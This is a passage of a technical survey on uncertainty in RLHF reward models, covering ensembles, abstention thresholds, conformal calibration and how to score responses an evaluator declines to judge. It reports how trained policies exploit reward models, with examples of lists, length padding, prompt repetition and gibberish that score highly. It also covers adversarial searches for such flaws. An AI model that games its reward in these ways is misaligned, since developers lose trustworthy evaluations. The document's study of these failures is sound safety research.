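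The savings may come with little loss of policy quality in some settings. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three full copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with a single copy that had three linear heads. Policies trained against the two ensembles scored similarly under a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and the multi-head version needed one pass through the comparisons instead of three. However, both ensembles started from the same fine-tuned language model, so the experiment compared two designs with limited diversity.

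Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how shared training affects disagreement between models that predict the next token. They trained models together up to some point, then branched them and continued training on differently ordered data. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed at the end of training, and the decline followed a power law. They infer that LoRA ensembles, whose members branch after all of pretraining, miss much of the diversity that separately trained models would have. If this also holds for reward models, ensembles that save compute by sharing training will tend to underestimate uncertainty.

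### False disagreement

An ensemble can also overstate uncertainty. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, so each member may settle on a different level. Suppose one model scores responses A, B and C at 1, 2 and 3, and another at 6, 7 and 8. The models agree on the ranking and on every gap, and would produce identical RLOO advantages. Yet the spread is 5/√2 = 3.54 for all three responses, so an evaluator that abstained on large spreads would discard them all.

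The first model scores another response, D, at 6, and the second scores it at 7. The models disagree sharply about how D compares with the other responses, since one puts it three points above C and the other puts it one point below.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Spread of raw scores | Spread after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
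| D | 6 | 7 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

On raw scores, the models seem to agree most on D, the only response they dispute. Centring fixes this by subtracting each model's average for the group (3 for the first, 7 for the second) before computing the spread. A, B and C still have a little uncertainty because D's score affects the average. This is appropriate for RLOO, since an error in D's score also changes the other responses' baselines. A developer who only wants to know whether the models agree on two particular responses can compare the gap between those responses' scores in each model. The gap between A and B is one point in both models, regardless of D's score.

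Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem during reward model training by adding the term η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, with η = 0.01, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term for its ensembles of heads and adapters and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. But the term acts only on training prompts, so members' scores can still differ by an offset on an unfamiliar prompt. Shifting each model's scores to average zero over the whole dataset is weaker still, because it removes a single offset and leaves those that vary between prompts. Centring within the group works on any prompt with at least two scored responses. Models trained on absolute labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", don't have this problem, so their raw scores can be compared directly.

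### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tests three of the cheap ensembles against the Bayesian linear head, which computes its uncertainty from a formula. The ensembles are:

- 20 small heads, each with two layers of 128 units, on a frozen language model
- 8 adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head
- 20 dropout masks applied to a policy trained directly on comparisons, whose probabilities supply the score.

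The study trained each method on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). It started from either general Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. To limit compute, it ran the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The test set was RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

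To count confident errors, *RewardUQ* puts an interval of two standard deviations on either side of each score (half a standard deviation for the linear head). A choice between two responses is confident if their intervals don't overlap. Let W be the share of all comparisons that the model gets right, CT the share it gets right with confidence, and CF the share it gets wrong with confidence. The study ranks models by

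CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

For example, suppose a model gets 80% of comparisons right. It is confidently right on 40% of all comparisons and confidently wrong on 4%. Its ranking score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. At this accuracy, one more percentage point of confident errors lowers the score 2.3 times as much as one more point of confident correct choices raises it. If the model abstained whenever it was not confident, it would judge 44% of the comparisons and get 91% of those right.

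The linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Both methods that use a frozen network did much better on a Skywork reward model than on a general language model, where they fell behind adapters and dropout. A frozen general model may not represent what distinguishes good responses from bad ones, which could explain the gap. Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns that the study attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, and the error in predicted preferences was typically below 10%. However, the small heads' confidence bounds became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

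The overlap test probably understates how well some of these models distinguish between responses. In the earlier example, A and B have mean scores of 3.5 and 4.5 and a spread of 3.54 each, so their intervals overlap almost completely even though both members score B a full point higher. The centring term limits this problem for the heads and adapters, but the linear head has no such term, and its uncertainty includes the undetermined level of the scores for each prompt. A test based on the uncertainty of the difference between two scores might rank the methods differently. The dropout result is also hard to interpret, because only that method derives its scores from a policy's probabilities, and such implicit reward models can fail badly when the wording of responses changes.

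*RewardUQ* did not use its reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, which it describes as a deliberate choice to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of that training. Its results are useful for choosing a method to try, but they don't show whether the estimates would remain reliable when a policy is trained to get high scores.

### Errors that every member shares

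The main objection to ensembles is that members often make the same mistakes. If member k's error on a response is b + eₖ, where b is common to all members and eₖ is its own, then b cancels when the scores are compared, and the spread reflects only eₖ. If b has variance 4 and eₖ has variance 1, a typical error is √5 = 2.24 points, but the spread is only about 1. Averaging five members reduces the typical error only to √4.2 = 2.05.

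Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for policies in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They treat the ensemble's members as independent draws from one training process. The difference in quality between the optimal policy for the members' average score and the optimal policy for the process's expected score shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of members. If the expected score equals the true one, a large ensemble removes the problem, but if training tends to overvalue length, more members only bring the policy closer to the one that best exploits length.

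Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble by copying a pretrained language model, giving each copy a new random output layer, and fine-tuning the whole copy on a random half of the data, which consisted of comparisons of summaries. They used the ensemble to decide which comparisons to label, repeatedly drawing 16 and choosing the one on which the members' preference probabilities varied most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting 417-million-parameter model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

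To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle model on the full dataset and used it to generate new labels, so that they knew the true preference probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Offsets in the members' rewards cannot explain the weak correlation, because preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they did not test this.

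Eisenstein and colleagues ran pretraining five times and built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members had different pretraining seeds and one whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They then trained policies with PPO. The table gives average quality on the helpful-assistant task, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The ensembles in the table average the scores of 220-million-parameter reward models.

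| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong KL penalty, ensembles made little difference. As the penalty weakened, quality collapsed with a single reward model and nearly collapsed with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Ensembles of separately pretrained members did much better, though quality still fell at the weakest penalty. With 3-billion-parameter members, quality kept rising for both kinds of ensemble even at a KL coefficient of 0.01. But these quality scores may be too high, because the model that produced them was trained on the same data as the ensemble members. Scores from PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

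Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that the separately pretrained members had in common. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the training comparisons were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source. On another task, policies trained against reward models that check factual consistency wrote short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, policies trained against individual members developed the same habit.

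Such agreement naturally results from fitting similar models to the same data. Suppose three ensemble members learn that each extra unit of length is worth 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points. For a response five units longer than any in the data, they predict gains of 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points. The spread is only 0.5, so the ensemble looks as confident as the linear head about a gain that may not exist.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give some reason to expect disagreement to become more informative in larger models. They divide a language model's avoidable error into a part that comes from disagreement, which pooling the ensemble's predictions removes, and a part that remains after pooling. For the DataDecide models trained on a text collection called Dolma, a tenfold increase in size cuts the first part by about 30% and the second by about 45%, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the error. Disagreement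 was also higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, as it should be if it measures unfamiliarity. But these ensemble members shared no training, and reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network share much more of their error, however large they are.

### Searching for disagreements

A developer can respond to this objection by looking for disagreements before a policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and another scores low. The attacker's reward is r₁ − w·r₂, where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the other model's score, and w is around 10. The attacker receives this reward only if r₁ exceeds the target's average score for the original policy's responses to the same prompt.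 Otherwise it receives a much lower reward.

Human judges agreed that the attacker's response was worse than an ordinary one, despite its higher score, in 100% of sampled cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation.

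Bukharin and colleagues then add about 1,000 pairs to the training data, with an ordinary response as chosen and the attacker's as rejected, and train a new reward model from scratch. No person labels these pairs. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the new 8-billion-parameter reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with conventional ones. In an experiment with a gold model, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the general approach. Its policies did better when trained against adversarially trained reward models and also tended to stay closer to the reference policy.

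This kind of training lets an abstaining evaluator score more inputs. Ensemble members that used to disagree about gibberish now all give it low scores, so the evaluator can score it low instead of abstaining.

The study also helps explain why Gleave and Irving found only weak correlations. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so small disagreements were almost useless for predicting quality. On the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. This suggests that an evaluator should abstain only when disagreement is large. However, the −0.70 may overstate how well disagreement predicts quality, because the paper uses one symbol both for the plain gap between the models and for r₁ − w·r₂, which depends mostly on the second model's score. If the correlation uses the weighted version, it may reflect little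 more than the second model's ability to recognise bad text.

Disagreement alone is a poor sign of low quality. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate under their strict criterion fell from 93% to 16%. Many responses on which two reward models disagree are good. Abstention can still work for these responses because it doesn't involve judging their quality, but the retraining step labels every response that passes the filter as worse than an ordinary one. Based on the human judgements, about a fifth of those labels would have been wrong or doubtful for the two Nemotron models. An original answer that only the target model scored highly could end up among the rejected examples, and the new reward model would learn to penalise it.

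The search also depends on at least one model scoring the response correctly. If both models overrate lists that answer nothing, the attacker would get very little reward for such lists, so the lists would never enter the new training data.

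## Deciding when to abstain

Distance and disagreement each give a number, but an evaluator also needs a rule for how high that number must be before it abstains.

### The cost of an error and the cost of abstaining

Suppose an evaluator can pick the better of two responses or abstain. The penalty is 1 for a wrong pick, 0 for a right pick, and c for abstaining. If p is the probability that the pick is right, the expected penalty for picking is 1 − p, so the evaluator should abstain when 1 − p exceeds c. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through c = 0.2, which makes five abstentions as bad as one error. The classifier should then commit only when one class has a probability above 80%, and it makes no difference whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

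Suppose people have checked the evaluator's verdicts on ten pairs. The table sorts the pairs by confidence. Each row shows what happens if the evaluator judges that pair and those above it and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Errors among judged pairs | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% | 1.6 |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0% | 1.4 |
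| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 2.2 |
| 0.86 | Right | 50% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0.82 | Right | 60% | 17% | 1.8 |
| 0.74 | Right | 70% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | Right | 90% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 0.53 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 3.0 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the fourth column against the third. Under Chow's rule, the model judges the six pairs with confidence above 0.80, for a total penalty of 1.8. In hindsight, judging only three would have reduced the penalty to 1.4, but one confident error accounts for the whole difference, and ten pairs are too few to tell whether such errors are common. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow found the optimal rule for the case where the true probabilities are known. Reward models and language-model judges are often overconfident, so applying the rule to their stated probabilities will lead to too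 few abstentions.

Chow's rule also treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike. For the two poems that split labellers evenly, p is 0.5, so the rule abstains for any c below 0.5 and discards a correct score. In policy training, the harm comes from an error in the gap between two scores. If the loss is the square of that error, the expected loss is the variance of the gap, and the evaluator should abstain when the variance exceeds c. Under this rule, it scores the poems and abstains on the proofs in an unfamiliar notation.

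*RewardUQ* shows how to express this in probabilities. If two responses score 3 and 2, each plus or minus 0.4, the gap lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the preference probability between 55% and 86%. The range would be narrow and centred on 50% for the poems, but might run from 5% to 95% for the proofs. To catch unfamiliar inputs, a developer should set the threshold on the width of the range, not on how close its middle is to 50%.

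### A response, a comparison or a whole prompt

A group of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons. Abstaining on one response discards three of them, and abstaining on the prompt discards all six. The evaluator can also abstain on individual comparisons.

For a reward model trained on preferences, comparisons are the best-defined unit for abstention, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Suppose responses A and B are in English, C and D are in French, and the model ranks well within each language but was never trained on comparisons between them. Abstaining on both French responses would discard the reliable comparison between C and D. The model can keep it by abstaining only on the four cross-language comparisons, but the training algorithm would then need a separate baseline for each language.

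Abstaining on a single response makes more sense for an evaluator with an absolute scale, such as one that returns the probability that an answer is correct. Abstaining on a whole prompt is reasonable when too few scored responses remain, because RLOO needs at least two.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from labelled examples, without assuming that the evaluator's probabilities are accurate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply it to language models that judge pairs. For a target error rate α, the procedure is as follows:

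1. Fix the evaluator and its uncertainty measure.
2. Collect pairs like those the evaluator will judge later, with human verdicts.
3. Run the evaluator on them and sort them from least to most uncertain.
4. Go down the list, counting the pairs so far (k) and the errors among them (e).
5. Set the threshold at the last point where (e + 1)/k is at most α. If there is no such point, abstain on everything.

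The formula adds one error to account for the new pair, whose label is unknown. In the ten-pair example with α = 30%, the last point that passes is the seventh pair, where (1 + 1)/7 is 29%. A developer who used only the observed error rate would have accepted all ten pairs, since three errors in ten is exactly 30%. With α = 10%, the evaluator would abstain on everything, because passing requires at least ten pairs even with no errors, and these ten include three errors.

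The method assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. The new pair is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays at or below α, although Badshah and colleagues state a theorem that it does. Suppose there are eleven pairs, and the evaluator is wrong only on one in the middle of the list. One pair is chosen at random as the new pair, and the other ten are used for calibration with α = 10%. If the new pair is the one the evaluator gets wrong, the calibration set contains no errors, so the evaluator judges the new pair incorrectly instead of abstaining. If the new pair is any other, the calibration set contains the error, no threshold passes, and the evaluator abstains. The error rate among accepted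 verdicts is therefore 100%.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that the standard proof requires that a more cautious threshold never increase the loss, but the error rate among accepted items can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Their version starts its search at the most cautious threshold, and its guarantee includes a correction for how much one calibration example can move the threshold. Violating the standard proof's requirement seems harmless with large calibration sets. Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 pairs and measured error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% against a target of 10%.

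Another way to meet the condition is to count wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs, because abstaining on more pairs can never raise that share. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses the standard theory, with a judge that returns both options when unsure and leaves the pair to people. But a guarantee over all pairs is weaker than one over only the judged pairs. If the evaluator judges half the pairs, an error rate of 10% over all pairs is 20% over the judged ones.

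### Judges that abstain

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) requires the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ for the particular calibration set a developer has collected, which is stricter than requiring it to hold on average over calibration sets. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it computes the highest true error rate that is plausible given the observed errors, and it stops before this bound exceeds α. With α and δ both at 10%, even a judge that makes no errors needs at least 22 verdicts to pass, and 100 verdicts can include at most five errors, compared with nine under the rule of Badshah and colleagues.

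To measure a judge's confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt it five times with different sets of example verdicts and average the probabilities. Each set comes from a different annotator where the data allow. This cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on one chat benchmark from 21.7% to 9.5%. They also arrange judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral abstains, and GPT-4 judges those on which both abstain. They calibrated on 500 pairs and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

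| Judge and threshold | Summaries judged | Runs reaching 90% agreement | Chat pairs judged | Runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold matched to observed errors | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, tested threshold | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The tested threshold met its guarantee and gave almost as much coverage as simply matching the observed errors. Using five prompts was less worthwhile. On the chat data, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair when it used five prompts, but only 0.66 times as much when it used one. With one prompt, it still judged 60.9% of the pairs.

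Jung and colleagues also collected several human verdicts on each of 600 chat pairs. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 81.5% when it abstained. This is good if the aim is agreement with people, but it suggests that the judge abstained partly because of aleatoric uncertainty. The study doesn't show that the judge can recognise unfamiliar responses.

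Badshah and colleagues measure confidence with only two calls to the judge, one for each order of the two responses. If a judge gives a response a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, and the judge abstains if the threshold is strict. At a target error rate of 10%, a 7-billion-parameter judge covered 25% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and 59% from RewardBench. A 70-billion-parameter judge covered 54% and 94%. At a target of 5%, coverage on MT-Bench fell to 2% for the small judge and 7% for the large one.

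All these guarantees are for pairs, while policy training scores groups. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends them to larger sets of candidates.

### Why policy training breaks the guarantee

The experiments above split one dataset at random, so the calibration and test pairs were exchangeable. Jung and colleagues also calibrated on some chatbots' responses and tested on others'. At an 85% target, coverage was 55%, and 91% of runs still met the target. But none of those chatbots had been trained against the judge.

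Training a policy keeps changing the evaluator's inputs. Suppose the evaluator is right on 95% of the familiar pairs that pass the threshold and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. If 4% of the passing pairs are unfamiliar at calibration, the error rate is 6.4%. If training raises that share to 40%, the error rate rises to 19% at the same threshold. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs will probably fall too, since optimization favors responses that the evaluator overrates. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every policy update violates exchangeability. It bounds how much an update can change the outcome and widens the safety margin accordingly. In policy training, this would require a bound on how quickly the evaluator's errors grow, which would be hard to obtain.

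A developer could reweight the old labels instead, so that a label counts twice if the new policy is twice as likely to write that response. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) derives weights that restore the guarantee when a model's own choices change its data. These weights quickly become extreme for long responses. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more probable, the whole response becomes 145 times more probable. If one of 500 calibration labels has a weight of 145 and the rest have a weight of 1, the estimate is about as noisy as one from 19 equally weighted labels. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of responses that the old policy never wrote.

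Prinster and colleagues point out that a guarantee for a fixed policy no longer holds if the developer uses the calibrated evaluator to select the policy, because selection favors policies that look less risky on the calibration data than they are. Training a policy against an abstaining evaluator is this kind of selection. They instead cap the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under a trusted one, and use the calibration data to choose the cap. This directly limits how far the new policy departs from the trusted one, but the developer must be able to observe the relevant errors on the trusted policy's responses.

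The simplest approach is to recalibrate on fresh responses by sampling from the current policy, collecting human labels and recomputing the threshold. If the evaluator judges half of all pairs, a calibration set with 100 judged pairs takes about 200 labels, and ten recalibrations in a run take 2,000. To keep the total chance of failure across all ten thresholds to 10%, each can have only a 1% chance, which raises the minimum number of flawless verdicts from 22 to 44. Each threshold is strictly valid only until the next policy update. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that giving recent examples more weight limits the damage from gradual drift, so older labels can still be used.

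*Calibrated Decision Rewards* suggests that frequent recalibration is sometimes unnecessary. It fitted the judge's two calibration parameters to 1,024 labelled responses from four other models, then froze them. During training on a broad set of mathematics problems, the judge's calibration error was 7.4%, about half that of a conventional judge built on the same language model. But during training on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. The paper proposes recalibrating with about a hundred fresh labels. Much of the change in calibration came from the choice of problems, so a developer should recalibrate when the prompts change as well as when the policy does.

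Recalibration moves the abstention threshold but doesn't improve the reward model's scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reward model stops being the best fit as the policy's responses shift, even if it was trained on unlimited data from the original policy. If the model ranks the new responses poorly, recalibration will only make it abstain more.

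### Filtering in practice

Lou and colleagues used thresholds in training, without a conformal guarantee. In one experiment, a policy wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts per round. Their reward model ranked the responses to form pairs, and they trained the policy directly on the pairs. Without filtering, the policy degenerated and did much worse than one trained with a reward model matched to the starting policy. It did better than the one trained with the matched reward model when they kept only the less uncertain half of the pairs.

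In a second experiment, Lou and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. With no threshold, the policy won 60.2% of comparisons against the starting model, with GPT-4 as judge. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all raised the win rate. The loosest, 50, raised it most, and they explain that the stricter ones left too few usable responses.

These results show that filtering can help a great deal, but they don't show that it helped by removing unfamiliar responses. The training experiments used the spread predicted by a single reward model, which is the paper's measure of aleatoric uncertainty, rather than disagreement within the ensemble. The spread was larger on data meant to be unfamiliar, but those data were numerical calculations, chosen because language models are bad at them. Arithmetic may be difficult for a reward model without being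 unfamiliar. The PPO experiment also penalised uncertain responses, which has a different effect from leaving them out.

### A threshold or a continuous weight

With a threshold of 0.80, the evaluator keeps a pair at 0.81 but discards one at 0.79, just as it discards one at 0.51. A continuous weight keeps some information from every score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a weight that equals 1 at zero uncertainty and falls gradually toward zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reweights GRPO advantages by the width of a conformal interval. The interval's validity again assumes exchangeability.

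*SPAR* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from offline reinforcement learning. It compared hard and soft filtering of recorded actions in simulated robot tasks. The two performed about equally well where data were plentiful. In a large maze with sparse rewards, soft filtering was much better, because the hard filter sometimes removed the steps that connected parts of the maze. A hard threshold could do similar damage if a policy has to pass through a few uncertain responses to reach better answers.

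A weight is also easy to misapply. In the group where responses A to D score 1, 2, 3 and 6, halving D's score because it is uncertain makes D tie with C at 3. But if the reward model had set all four scores ten points lower, halving D's −4 would give −2 and increase its lead over C from three points to five. With a preference-trained reward model, the weight should therefore multiply the advantage rather than the raw score. Even then, a weight of 0.2 only reduces a ten-point error to two points.

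The main argument for a hard threshold is that people can check how well it works. It separates the responses the evaluator scored from those it didn't, so an auditor can sample the scored ones and count errors, and the developer can send the rest to a better judge. An auditor can test the claim that at most 10% of the scores are wrong, but has no equally simple way to test whether a response should have had a weight of 0.3. A sensible compromise is to use a hard threshold and record the underlying uncertainty, so that the developer can later work out what a different threshold would have done.

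### Watching the abstention rate

With a threshold set, a developer can also track coverage, the share of inputs on which the model does not abstain, without needing labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a method that takes a sample of familiar data, chooses a confidence threshold and computes a lower bound that coverage should rarely fall below. If coverage in a window of new inputs keeps falling below the bound, the inputs have probably changed. In tests on images, with changes ranging from simple noise to adversarial examples, the method detected shifts better overall than the alternatives and took far less computation.

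During policy training, the alarm has to account for responses being grouped by prompt. Suppose the evaluator abstains on 20% of responses at calibration, and each training step has 32 prompts with eight responses each. The expected number of abstentions is then 51 out of 256. If abstentions were independent across responses, the standard deviation would be 6.4, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the expected number would go off at about 70. If the evaluator always scored all eight responses to a prompt or abstained on all eight, the standard deviation would be 18 and the alarm level about 105. Averaging over several steps makes smaller changes detectable. Running the evaluator on the reference policy's responses to the same prompts shows whether the policy has changed or the prompts have become less familiar.

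A rising abstention rate means that the threshold is catching unfamiliar inputs, as intended. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) found that abstaining on such inputs made prediction intervals almost perfectly calibrated on all six synthetic datasets, while the share of inputs that received a prediction clearly fell. During policy training, a rising rate indicates that the policy is moving beyond what the reward model can judge, and that it is time to collect labels or slow down. A developer who always discards the most uncertain half, as Lou and colleagues did in their first experiment, fixes the rate at 50% and has to watch the cut-off value instead.

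A falling abstention rate is harder to interpret. The policy may have stopped writing strange responses, or it may have settled on an exploit that the evaluator scores confidently, like the lists that fooled every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. People can distinguish the two by regularly labelling a small random sample of scored responses. If abstentions fall while the error rate in that sample rises, the policy has probably found an exploit.

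## What score, if any, to give an unscored response

The simplest way to handle an unscored response is to give it a zero, but the effect then depends on the arbitrary constant in the reward model's other scores. The table shows the RLOO advantages for two reward models when the training code enters a zero for D. Both models abstain on D, and their scores for A, B and C differ only by a constant.

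| Response | Model 1 score | Advantage | Model 2 score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.33 | −4 | −2.33 |
| B | 3 | +1.00 | −3 | −1.00 |
| C | 4 | +2.33 | −2 | +0.33 |
| D (unscored) | 0 | −3.00 | 0 | +3.00 |

Training lowers D's probability with Model 1 and raises it with Model 2, and B's probability also moves in opposite directions with the two models. If these are the only four responses, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1, D's probability under the optimal policy is 1.2% with Model 1 and 83% with Model 2.

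Zero has a better record in offline reinforcement learning. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) rescaled the rewards in records of simulated robots so that zero was the lowest the task allowed, then gave zero to every unlabelled step. This often worked better than training a model to fill in the missing rewards. According to their analysis, zeros do little harm if the unlabelled data are mostly poor, or if labels are missing at random, because the zeros then shrink every action's average reward by the same factor. But an abstaining evaluator withholds scores from unfamiliar responses in particular, not at random, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no lowest score.

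### The neutral value

A developer who has no idea whether the unscored responses are good might want training to leave their probability alone. The score that does this follows from the standard optimum, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Let p be the total reference probability of the unscored responses to a prompt, and give each of them the score c. Their total probability at the optimum is then

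p · exp(c/β) / (p · exp(c/β) + (1 − p) · M), with M = E_ref[exp(r/β) | scored].

M is the average of exp(r/β) over the scored responses, weighted by their reference probabilities. The fraction equals p exactly when exp(c/β) = M, which gives the neutral value:

c = β · log E_ref[exp(r/β) | scored].

Each individual unscored response also keeps its own reference probability, because the same score multiplies all of them by the same factor.

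Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first scores 1, the second scores 0, and the third is unscored. If β = 0.5, then M = (e² + 1)/2 = 4.19, and the neutral value is 0.5 · log 4.19 = 0.717.

| Score given to the unscored response | Response scoring 1 | Response scoring 0 | Unscored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 87.4% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
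| 0 | 83.1% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.717 | 70.5% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 61.1% | 8.3% | 30.6% |

The odds between the two scored responses are the same in every row, so c only affects their total probability. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt adds the same constant to the neutral value, so the neutral value avoids the problem with zero. If the reward model badly overrates a scored response, the neutral value also rises enough that the response takes probability only from the other scored responses.

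Giving the unscored response the example's average score of 0.5 cuts its probability from 20% to 13.9%, because training shifts probability toward the response with the higher score. The neutral value, which would keep the probability at 20%, always lies between the average and the highest score. With β = 5 it would be 0.525, close to the average because the policy barely changes, and with β = 0.1 it would be 0.931.

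*Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula, taken over all responses, as the highest achievable value of the expected score minus the KL penalty. The neutral value is therefore the expected score of the scored responses once the policy has learned to choose among them, minus the KL penalty for that change. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the formula before training by sampling N responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scoring them and computing β · log of the average exp(r/β). A developer could estimate the neutral value in the same way by dropping the responses on which the evaluator abstains.

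This estimate can be poor when β is small, because a few high scores dominate the average. Suppose 1% of the scored responses to a hard problem are correct and score 1, the rest score 0, and β = 0.1. The neutral value is 0.54, but a sample of eight scored responses contains no correct one 92% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. If 20% of all responses were unscored, giving them a score of zero would reduce their share to 0.1%.

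Another estimate of the neutral value uses responses from the policy during training. When the unscored responses have the neutral value, the penalised score r − β · log(π/π_ref) of every scored response equals that value at the optimum. In the example, it is 1 − 0.5 · log(0.705/0.4) = 0.717 for the better response and the same for the worse one. An algorithm that subtracts the KL penalty from each score can therefore average the penalised scores of the scored responses, give that average to each unscored response, and then subtract the unscored response's own penalty. The average starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.717 as the policy improves.

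The trained policy's average raw score on the scored responses is 0.881. Using this raw average instead would raise the unscored response's probability too far, to 25.8%. So filling in the mean can lower or raise the probability of unscored responses, depending on whether the mean comes from the reference policy or the current one.

### What masking does

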